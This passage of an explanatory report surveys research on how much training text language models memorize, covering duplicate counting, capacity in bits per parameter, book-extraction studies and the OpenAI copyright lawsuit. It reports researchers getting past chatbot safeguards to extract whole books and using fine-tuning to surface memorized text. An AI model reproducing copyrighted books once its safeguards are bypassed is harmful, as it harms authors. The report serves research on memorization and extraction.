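| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

The model combined overlapping pieces of different versions, which is why Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory. Four changes barely reduced memorization, but when evenly spaced they were enough to hide the copies from a filter that looks for runs of 50 identical tokens. *Merlin* (2026), which is about removing repeated text from prompts, sums up this research by counting a fuzzy duplicate as about 0.8 of an exact one. No single factor can hold for all fuzzy duplicates, though, because most of the gain in memorization from the extra versions disappeared when 32 tokens were replaced.

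The planted text made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, far more than any passage would in ordinary training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how altered copies compare with exact ones than of how much a large model memorizes.

Fuzzy duplicates also complicate the older studies, which counted only exact copies. Shilov and colleagues examined repeated sequences in The Pile and found that almost 30% had at least one other version with no more than four tokens replaced. One in ten had as many fuzzy duplicates as exact ones. If a study reports that models memorize text after a certain number of exact copies, the models may have seen the text twice as often once fuzzy duplicates are counted.

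### Removing repeats from the test instead

"Deduplicated" can also describe the test sample, and deduplicating the sample has a quite different effect on a reported rate. Suppose a training set contains 900 passages that occur once and a licence notice that occurs 100 times. A model can complete the licence notice and nine of the other passages.

| Procedure | Completed | Tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
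| Test every passage, including repeats | 109 | 1,000 | 10.9% |
| Test each distinct passage once | 10 | 901 | 1.1% |
| Remove the repeats, train a new model and test that | 9 | 901 | 1.0% |

The third row assumes that the new model can no longer complete the licence but still completes the other nine passages. The second and third rates are almost the same, but only the third procedure changed what a model memorized. In the second, the original model can still complete the licence, and the rate is lower only because the licence is counted once.

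Both sampling methods are valid. Including repeats estimates how much of the training text a model can complete. Testing each distinct passage once estimates how many different passages it can complete, which is more useful to someone worried about a unique document. Researchers who describe their data as deduplicated should specify whether they mean the training data or the test sample.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected

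In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) divided everything a model could complete into three groups instead of removing repeated text from the count. They used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile and counted a passage as memorized if the model, given a 32-token prefix, produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

- **Recited** passages have at least six copies in the corpus. Many are licences, religious texts and standard web code.
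- **Reconstructed** passages follow a simple pattern, such as one phrase over and over or a list of rising numbers. A model can produce these without having seen them.
- **Recollected** passages are all the rest: they have few exact copies and fit neither pattern.

Recited text was the largest group for every model, even though Pythia's developers had removed duplicate documents. This kind of deduplication does not remove a passage that recurs in many otherwise different documents.

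Recollected text grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstructed text hardly grew, which suggests that even the smallest model had learned to count and repeat. The total number of memorized passages also rose with size, so the largest model memorized many more of these rare passages than the smallest.

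Some of those passages were probably less rare than they looked. Prashanth and colleagues found a lot of legal and religious text among them, and suspect that the models had learned from other editions or translations with slightly different wording. Given the evidence for mosaic memory, 11.34% probably overestimates the share of memorized text that a model learned from only a few exposures. The simple rules for identifying reconstructed text also miss more complicated templates, which end up in the recollected group.

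### Predicting what a model will memorize

If memorization depends on copies, patterns and how easily a model learns a passage, a developer might be able to predict it before training. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tried to predict it for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models from three families on six datasets, making one pass through a million sequences of 128 tokens. They measured memorization by discoverable extraction, with the usual 50-token prefix and suffix. For Pythia 1.4B, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on the Enron emails.

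Borkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using only measurements from before fine-tuning:

1. How far a compression program can shrink the sequence.
2. How well the base model already predicts it, and how much this varies from token to token.
3. How strongly a single training step on the sequence would change the model, and how much it would improve the prediction.

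To keep the task from being too easy, the researchers removed near-duplicates from the classifier's data, along with memorized sequences that the base model could already complete. For Pythia 1.4B, the classifier ranked a memorized sequence above an unmemorized one 90.0% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. It also worked on datasets and model families it hadn't been trained on.

Repeated text explained much of the memorization in chat logs. When the researchers left duplicates in, a classifier given only each sequence's copy count and compressibility scored about 0.95. When they removed duplicates, compressibility alone gave a score of 0.78.

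The classifier was less reliable as a filter on new data. Inspecting the highest-scoring 1% of sequences would catch 94.6% of those that Pythia memorized from general web text, but only 7.2% of those from chat logs. Even in the top 0.1% of the web text, only about 6% of sequences were memorized, though that is about 380 times the overall rate. Removing the highest-scoring sequences and fine-tuning again still substantially reduced memorization, with almost no loss of performance.

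Leaving out text that the base model could already complete helps isolate the effect of fine-tuning but doesn't prove that the model memorized each remaining sequence. A model fine-tuned on a million emails gets better at predicting emails in general, including some it has never seen. If the base model already predicted 49 of the 50 tokens, that improvement could be enough to get the last one right. Running the same before-and-after test on emails left out of the training data would show how often this happens.

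Larger models memorized more here too. In the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the memorization rate grew as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the dataset. A model ten times larger would therefore memorize about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences from the same fine-tuning data.

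## How many bits a model can store

A model's parameters take up a fixed amount of storage, so there must be a limit to how much training text it can memorize. Extraction tests can't find that limit, because they miss passages that the model has only partly memorized. Morris and colleagues tried to find it by measuring memorization in bits.

### Memorization as saved bits

A language model can also compress text. If it gives a passage the probability *p*, anyone with the same model can store that passage in about −log₂ *p* bits. A passage with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

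Morris and colleagues define memorization as the saving that the model makes possible. Let H(*x*) be the length of the shortest description of a passage *x*, and H(*x* | *M*) its length for someone who has the trained model *M*. A reference model *R* stands for the general patterns in the data. Then:

- total memorization = H(*x*) − H(*x* | *M*)
- unintended memorization = H(*x* | *R*) − H(*x* | *R*, *M*)
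- generalization = total memorization − unintended memorization

Only unintended memorization is specific to the training data, since the total also includes spelling and grammar. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a text, so Morris and colleagues estimate description lengths from the models' probabilities. When both models are available, they use whichever gives the passage the higher probability.

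*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to an artificial language with 60 words and six-word strings. Encoding a string takes 35.44 bits with no knowledge of the language and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar, because only two million strings are grammatical. If a trained model encodes a particular string in 5 bits, it saves 30.44 bits, of which 14.51 are generalization and 15.93 are unintended memorization.

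Real languages have no such exact baseline, so the estimate depends on the reference model. A weak reference model makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorization. If the reference model has memorized the same software licence as the trained model, the licence looks like general knowledge.

### Filling models with random strings

Random strings avoid this problem because they contain no patterns to learn, so any saving on them must come from memorization. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

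Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.64 bits each. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the space for each parameter raised capacity by only about 9%. These measurements used models with up to about 20 million parameters, although other experiments in the same study used models with up to 1.5 billion.

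Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, got a similar result with a model of 2.2 million parameters. Their strings had 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 704 bits. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slightly. On random strings it hadn't seen, the model saved less than a quarter of a bit per string.

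Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that people train on top of an unchanged model and often share separately. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and where they were attached. At 2 bits per parameter, a typical 40-million-parameter adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

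In another experiment, they planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the data used to fine-tune an adapter. After three passes, the adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits per number for numbers that occurred once in the data, 18.9 bits for those that occurred four times and 23.8 bits for those that occurred 16 times. When 18.9 bits of a number are stored, 7.5 bits are missing, so random sampling would produce the number about once in 180 tries. A test that uses greedy decoding could easily count it as not memorized.

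### Storing facts instead of strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthday, employer and other details in varying sentences, then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to encode the facts the models had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. Compressing the parameters to 8 bits each after training did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

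Other training text can reduce capacity much further. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact. When a special token was added at the start of the useful texts, they stored half as much.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned too few settings. They looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Its width (the number of values representing each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which suggests that capacity could grow far faster than the number of parameters.

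But this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of parameters for every token. In these experiments, every person or place in a fact was its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the smallest model that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside the table. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, close to the older estimate for facts.

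In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the random-string method to inputs that each have one random answer, and obtained the lowest recent figure.

| Study | What the model stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 to 3.83, depending on precision |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the same model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
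| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 at 1,000 exposures, 1 at 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

The figure of 3.6 bits is therefore a reasonable estimate for random strings after very long training, but it doesn't hold for every task and architecture.

### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. With larger datasets, the models memorized more until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorization fell as the models relied more on patterns that many passages share. The first version of the study called this "grokking", a term for generalization that begins long after a model has fitted its training data. The version published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word in its abstract.

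A model can generalize before it runs out of room to memorize. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock and answers follow an exact rule. Some models had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize every training example, yet learned the rule without memorizing first. Song and Ye suggest that the outcome depends on whether a model memorizes or learns the rule faster, and that larger models memorize faster. Web text has no single rule of this kind, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it does limit how widely that finding applies.

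Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict the success of membership inference, which means guessing whether a passage was in the training data. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines how many members a test finds with how often it is right when it says "member". The law they fitted has this form:

F1 = ½ × (1 + *c*₁ × σ(*c*₂ × (*D*/*C* + *c*₃)))

*D* is the size of the dataset, *C* is the model's capacity, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because *c*₂ is negative, the score falls towards 0.5, the score expected from guessing, as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. The published formula has the ratio upside down, as *C*/*D*, which would not give the limit that Morris and colleagues describe.

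The researchers tested the law on two larger models, using datasets sized so that the law predicted a score of 0.75. The actual scores were off by about 4 and 9 percentage points, so the law is only a rough guide even within the study. It also describes an average passage in deduplicated text, whereas in the Hubble experiment, passages that appeared 64 times were easy to detect even in a training set of 500 billion tokens.

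### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens and spread this capacity evenly, each token would get about 0.002 bits. A 50-token passage would get about 0.1 bits, which would make it about 7% more probable, an increase too small for any extraction test to detect.

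Models don't spread their capacity evenly, because they memorize repeated text far more strongly than text that appears once in their training data. Suppose a novel is 130,000 tokens long, and a reference model that wasn't trained on it needs 4 bits per token to encode it, which corresponds to an average probability of 1/16.

| Text to store word for word | Bits needed | Share of the model's capacity |
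|---|---|---|
| One novel | 520,000 | 0.0018% |
| 1,000 such novels | 520 million | 1.8% |
| All 15 trillion tokens, at the same rate | 60 trillion | About 2,100 times the capacity |

After storing a thousand novels whole, the model would still have about 0.0019 bits for each remaining training token. The small average therefore rules out the model memorizing most of its training data, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model memorized any particular book. Morris and colleagues found a rare passage stored whole in a model that had trained on more text than it could hold. Luo and colleagues note that other researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models.

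The same arithmetic is consistent with the 1% of The Pile that GPT-J could complete. That 1% is about 8 gigabytes, or 3 billion tokens at the 127 characters per 50 tokens that Carlini and colleagues counted. Storing it at 4 bits per token would take about 13 billion bits, and GPT-J's 6 billion parameters could hold almost 22 billion. GPT-J probably used far fewer than 13 billion bits, since a model has to store a repeated licence only once.

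All of this assumes that 3.6 bits per parameter still holds for a model 400 times larger than any in the original capacity measurements. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits to relate the knowledge in closed commercial models to their parameter counts. For a trillion-parameter model, that means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000 from the largest model measured, which had 20 million parameters. Capacity grew steadily with size among the small models, but nobody has filled a large model with random strings to check whether this continues.

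A large model probably memorizes much less than 28.8 billion bits. The small models were trained on the same strings repeatedly, but a large model may be trained on most of its text only a few times, and it also uses parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. Better training methods could raise the limit, though, because these experiments show only how much models stored with current methods.

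### Why accuracy may require some memorization

Some memorization may be necessary for a model to do well. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues this for classifiers, which learn to assign labels to examples. Feldman says an algorithm memorizes an example's label if it is much more likely to get that label right when trained with the example than without it. Zhang and colleagues later made the same comparison for text.

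Suppose a program learns to name birds from *n* photographs. Common species appear in hundreds of them, but many rare species appear in only one. If the other photographs contain no clue to the name of one of these rare species, the program can get the name right only by memorizing the label.

Memorizing the label of a species seen only once helps with new photographs if the species turns up again. A species that makes up about one in *n* of all bird photographs probably will, but a far rarer one almost never will. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the program's best strategy is to memorize both labels, even though the rarer species' label will almost never be useful.

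Not memorizing reduces accuracy more when more of the data is rare. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

Differential privacy offers some evidence, because it prevents a model from memorizing the label of any single example. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which accuracy was 92.8% without differential privacy and 82.7% with it. This drop and the weaker performance of the model in *VaultGemma* both fit the theory, but the noise that provides the privacy may also make common patterns harder to learn.

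In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed prediction problems and proved that any sufficiently accurate algorithm for them must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. One of these problems is a variant of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is closer to what language models do. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. Less memorization is also needed when there is more data on each case, according to work summarized in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026).

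In language models, the argument is most convincing for arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives birthdays as an example, because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. A model that can give a person's birthday must have stored it, which takes about 8.5 bits for the day and month. Some of the memorization that makes a model accurate can therefore also expose personal information.

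A model can store a date without storing the sentence that contained it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned facts from biographies whose wording kept changing, and could answer questions about those facts. Feldman's argument concerns labels that a classifier has seen once, while most of the text that researchers extract from language models occurs many times in the training data. The argument therefore doesn't explain why a model would need to reproduce a popular novel word for word.

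## How much of a specific book can be recovered

A novelist who sues an AI company wants to know how much of her own book the model has memorized, and she can't learn that from an average over the training data. For example, tests on random passages suggest that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized about 0.6% of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. If all the books were the same length, the model could have memorized 1,200 of them from cover to cover and nothing from the rest, or about two pages of every book.

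*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* but very little of most other books.

### A window that slides through the book

The researchers computed generation probabilities along the whole length of each book:

1. Take the first 100 tokens and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
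2. Compute the probability that the model generates the suffix exactly, using top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40.
3. Move forward ten characters and do the same again, until the end of the book.
4. Mark every character that lies in at least one suffix with a probability of τ or more.

Coverage is then the share of the book that has been marked:

coverage(τ) = marked characters / all characters in the book

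*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so the procedure tests about 27,000 overlapping passages. The passages overlap because outsiders don't know where the developer cut the book into pieces for training, and a model that fails to reproduce the text from one starting point may succeed from another a few words later.

Because the passages overlap, coverage differs from the share of passages that pass. Fifty tokens of a novel run to about 200 characters. If only one of the 27,000 suffixes in *Gatsby* passed, the success rate would be 0.004%, but coverage would be 0.07%, about 20 times higher. So a book's coverage shouldn't be compared directly with an average extraction rate, even for the same model.

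The researchers normally set τ at 0.001, far above the matched threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. They ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

Another control used Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could still complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

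The tester has to supply the book's actual text before every suffix, so someone without the book couldn't use this method to read it, even if coverage is high.

### Most books and a few exceptions

The latest version of the study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. The researchers drew half of the books at random from Books3 and picked the other half themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. Famous books are probably overrepresented compared with Books3 as a whole, so the sample can't show what share of all books a model has memorized.

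Even so, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, the model that most often had the highest coverage. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Book | Model | Coverage at a probability of 0.01 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 |
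|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual threshold of 0.001, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* rises to about 96.3%. The results for *1984* are similar, with coverage at that threshold including effectively the whole novel and missing only an editor's foreword and an appendix. At a threshold of 0.25, where the model would produce the true suffix about once in four tries, coverage is still 54.39%.

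A model doesn't necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. Repetition on other websites probably explains why models memorize more of popular books, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Other large models also memorized substantial parts of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, though less than Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B, all of similar size. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of a book than older ones of similar size. The developers made different choices about data and training, and the experiments can't separate the effects of those choices.

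### Generating the whole of *Harry Potter*

High coverage suggested that Llama 3.1 70B might be able to write out *Harry Potter* without being given the book's actual text along the way. The researchers prompted it with only the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used beam search to generate the continuation 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its earlier output as context.

The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. When it did, the researchers' program added the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE", and the model continued.

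A single error could have ruined the rest of the text, since the model generated each new passage from its earlier output. It kept reproducing the book because, given a long stretch of *Harry Potter* as context, it often assigned the true continuation a probability close to 1. The researchers call this an extreme case, and it doesn't show that half of a book with 50% coverage could be generated this way, because generation could fail at the first gap.

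### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots don't offer beam search and may block long quotations. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether whole books could still be extracted from them in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave four systems the opening words of a book and asked for the rest. If the reply roughly matched the book's text, they kept asking for more until the system refused or signalled the end of the book, or until they reached a fixed number of requests.

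Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers overcame their safeguards. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the repeated requests.

| System | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Requests for more text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
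| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Each percentage comes from a single run, and Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each system to recover as much text as possible. The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the systems by how much they had memorized. The researchers ran the tests in August and September 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about the companies' current models.

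*Harry Potter* was one of the books recovered most fully. The researchers tried thirteen books published before 2020, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. None of the four systems reproduced more than the opening of *The Duchess War*, a historical romance by Courtney Milan.

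### How the score joins fragments

Over thousands of words, a chatbot makes small slips that break up an exact match. Ahmed and colleagues joined the fragments and discarded short matches in four steps:

1. Find runs of identical words that appear in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is no more than two words, then discard any result shorter than 20 words.
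3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discard any result shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

Each gap must also be about the same length in both texts, so that the method doesn't join unrelated passages.

Suppose an output matches the book for 60 words, gets one word wrong, matches for another 30, gets eight wrong and then matches for 25. Step 2 joins the first two runs into one of 90 words. Step 3 adds the last run, so all 115 matching words count. An output with only an isolated match of 80 words would score zero, although a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

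The score is therefore more likely to understate copying than to overstate it. It can also miss passages that come out in the wrong order. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems had been trained, and none of them got past its opening. This was expected, but it means the scoring steps never ran on unseen text. That is a small weakness, because 100 matching words are strong evidence of copying on their own.

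A high score doesn't guarantee a clean copy, because the score doesn't account for extra text in the output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but repeated long stretches of the novel. Percentages also don't show how much text a model reproduced, because books differ in length. Grok 3 reproduced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3% of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter*, or 4.0%.

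### Further training on one author's books

Further training can bring out text that chatbot training has hidden. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose in the style of a given author. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

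For 30 of the books, the models were fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the other 51, they were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books, and the test books were by 32 other writers. In both cases, the models reproduced long passages word for word, the longest more than 460 words. Murakami's books don't contain those passages, and the summaries were far too short to supply them, so the models must have memorized them in earlier training.

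Liu and colleagues' headline result, that the models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of a book, is much less certain. To measure coverage, they generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, marked each run of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book, and combined the marks from all the outputs. Average coverage was 35.24% in the same-author tests and 48.54% in the Murakami tests. The second figure is probably higher because that group included many bestsellers, such as *Twilight* and *The Da Vinci Code*. Across the test books, coverage rose with the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads (correlation 0.70).

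Coverage can come from long verbatim passages or from short matches. GPT-4o's coverage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* was 60.81%, and its longest match in a single output was 225 words, which is clear memorization. DeepSeek-V3.1's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* was 38.92%, but its longest match was only 18 words, so the matches might be mostly common phrases.

### Five words or thirty-seven

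A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both book studies described above, criticized this measure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). He accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction but argues that five words are far too few to prove memorization, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He counts 24 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51% but no match longer than 20 words.

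The prompts could also give away some of the text. Suppose the summary of the Wexcombe sentence reads: "A flood left the harbour clock in Wexcombe eleven minutes slow, but councillors keep voting not to repair it." A model that has never seen the original could easily write that the clock had been "eleven minutes slow since the flood", which matches six words of the original. Liu and colleagues removed any part of a match that shared five consecutive words with the prompt. The summary shares at most three consecutive words with the original, so all six matching words would still count.

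Liu and colleagues haven't reported running their whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which is the kind of matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on artificial stories instead of real books, and described the result as almost no extraction. But in that experiment, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after. Cooper objects that 19.4% can't be dismissed as almost nothing in a control if it would be treated as a fifth of a book in the main results.

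The November 2026 version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, two months after Cooper's critique, answers some of these points. It breaks coverage down by match length. In the Murakami tests, 76.6% of the coverage came from matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% from matches of 50 words or more. If that split holds for the average book, the long matches covered less than 3% of its text.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. When they compared the models' outputs for one book with an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.10%, well below the averages in the main tests. This is good evidence that common phrases alone don't explain the results. But the models wrote those outputs from summaries of a different story, with different characters and events, so the comparison can't show how many matches a model would produce from a summary of the right book if it hadn't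 memorized the text.

In another check, the amount of overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. The prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the long matches, but this check provides little evidence about the short ones, which make up most of the coverage.

The long passages are therefore convincing evidence that all three models had memorized parts of these books, but the coverage figures aren't good estimates of how much. The method also wouldn't give anyone a readable copy, because the matches are scattered through about 100 books' worth of output for every book tested, and finding them requires the original. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* adds the legal objection that a single reproduced passage doesn't compete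 with the whole book.

### Why one book has several percentages

Two tests of the same book can give different results because they use different models, as with Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B on *Harry Potter*, but results can also differ for the same model.

The match rule alone can turn a noticeable percentage into zero. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had 6.3% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* with five-word matches, but its longest match was 18 words. The rule for the commercial chatbots discards anything under 100 words, so it would almost certainly have given zero. Neither rule counts a close retelling. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and similar events, but it scored zero because the wording was different.

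Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports the same test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a book the model had not seen in training, and coverage stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice. The increase for *Beloved* is therefore memorization that the shorter prefixes missed.

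The share of a book recovered also depends on how much effort researchers put into extracting it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so we can't tell from its 4.0% whether it had memorized the later chapters. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a second test on several books, starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals. This gave the model more of the true text, so the results aren't comparable with those from a single opening sentence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of *Harry Potter* recovered varied considerably across nine combinations of settings.

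The effect of chatbot training is easiest to see in a model available both before and after it, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in its series. Liu and colleagues tested both versions with their five-word measure. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with matches of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on other text raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The short matches make the exact figures uncertain, but such a large rise suggests that chatbot training had mostly hidden the books rather than removed them.

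## What real ChatGPT conversations showed in court

Researchers have deliberately extracted whole books from chatbots, but most users don't try to. The fullest evidence of what chatbots reproduce for these users comes from a lawsuit. News publishers, including The New York Times, and book authors, including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. A judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and experts on both sides searched them for the plaintiffs' works.

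OpenAI reported the results in September 2026, in two briefs asking the court to decide the cases without a trial. The briefs give only OpenAI's side, and much of the other side's evidence remains sealed. The models at issue range from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the results describe older systems.

### Short passages, very rarely

In the news case, OpenAI reports that its expert found 24 verbatim matches with the publishers' articles, or 0.00012% of the conversations. The publishers' experts calculated rates from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group. OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words.

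In the books case, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 instances in 95 million outputs (individual replies, of which a conversation usually contains several), this time counting near-verbatim matches too. Twelve of the passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The plaintiffs searched a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations and found 31 instances.

These passages are short by the standards of extraction research. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or roughly 25 to 37 words, and many of the book passages might not have been that long. At most one would have met the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used for commercial chatbots.

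OpenAI also states that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017% of a book, which is hard to reconcile with the longest passage, at 122 words. A book would need about 718,000 words for that percentage to be right, and *A Game of Thrones* has about 306,000, judging by another percentage in the same brief. The discrepancy matters little, because 122 words are a tiny part of any ordinary novel.

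A match isn't evidence of memorization if the user pasted in the article or ChatGPT copied the sentence from a page it had just found on the web.

Few users seem to have received someone else's prose without knowing it. OpenAI's expert reviewed the 68 instances identified in the two sides' first reports and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

### One count, several percentages

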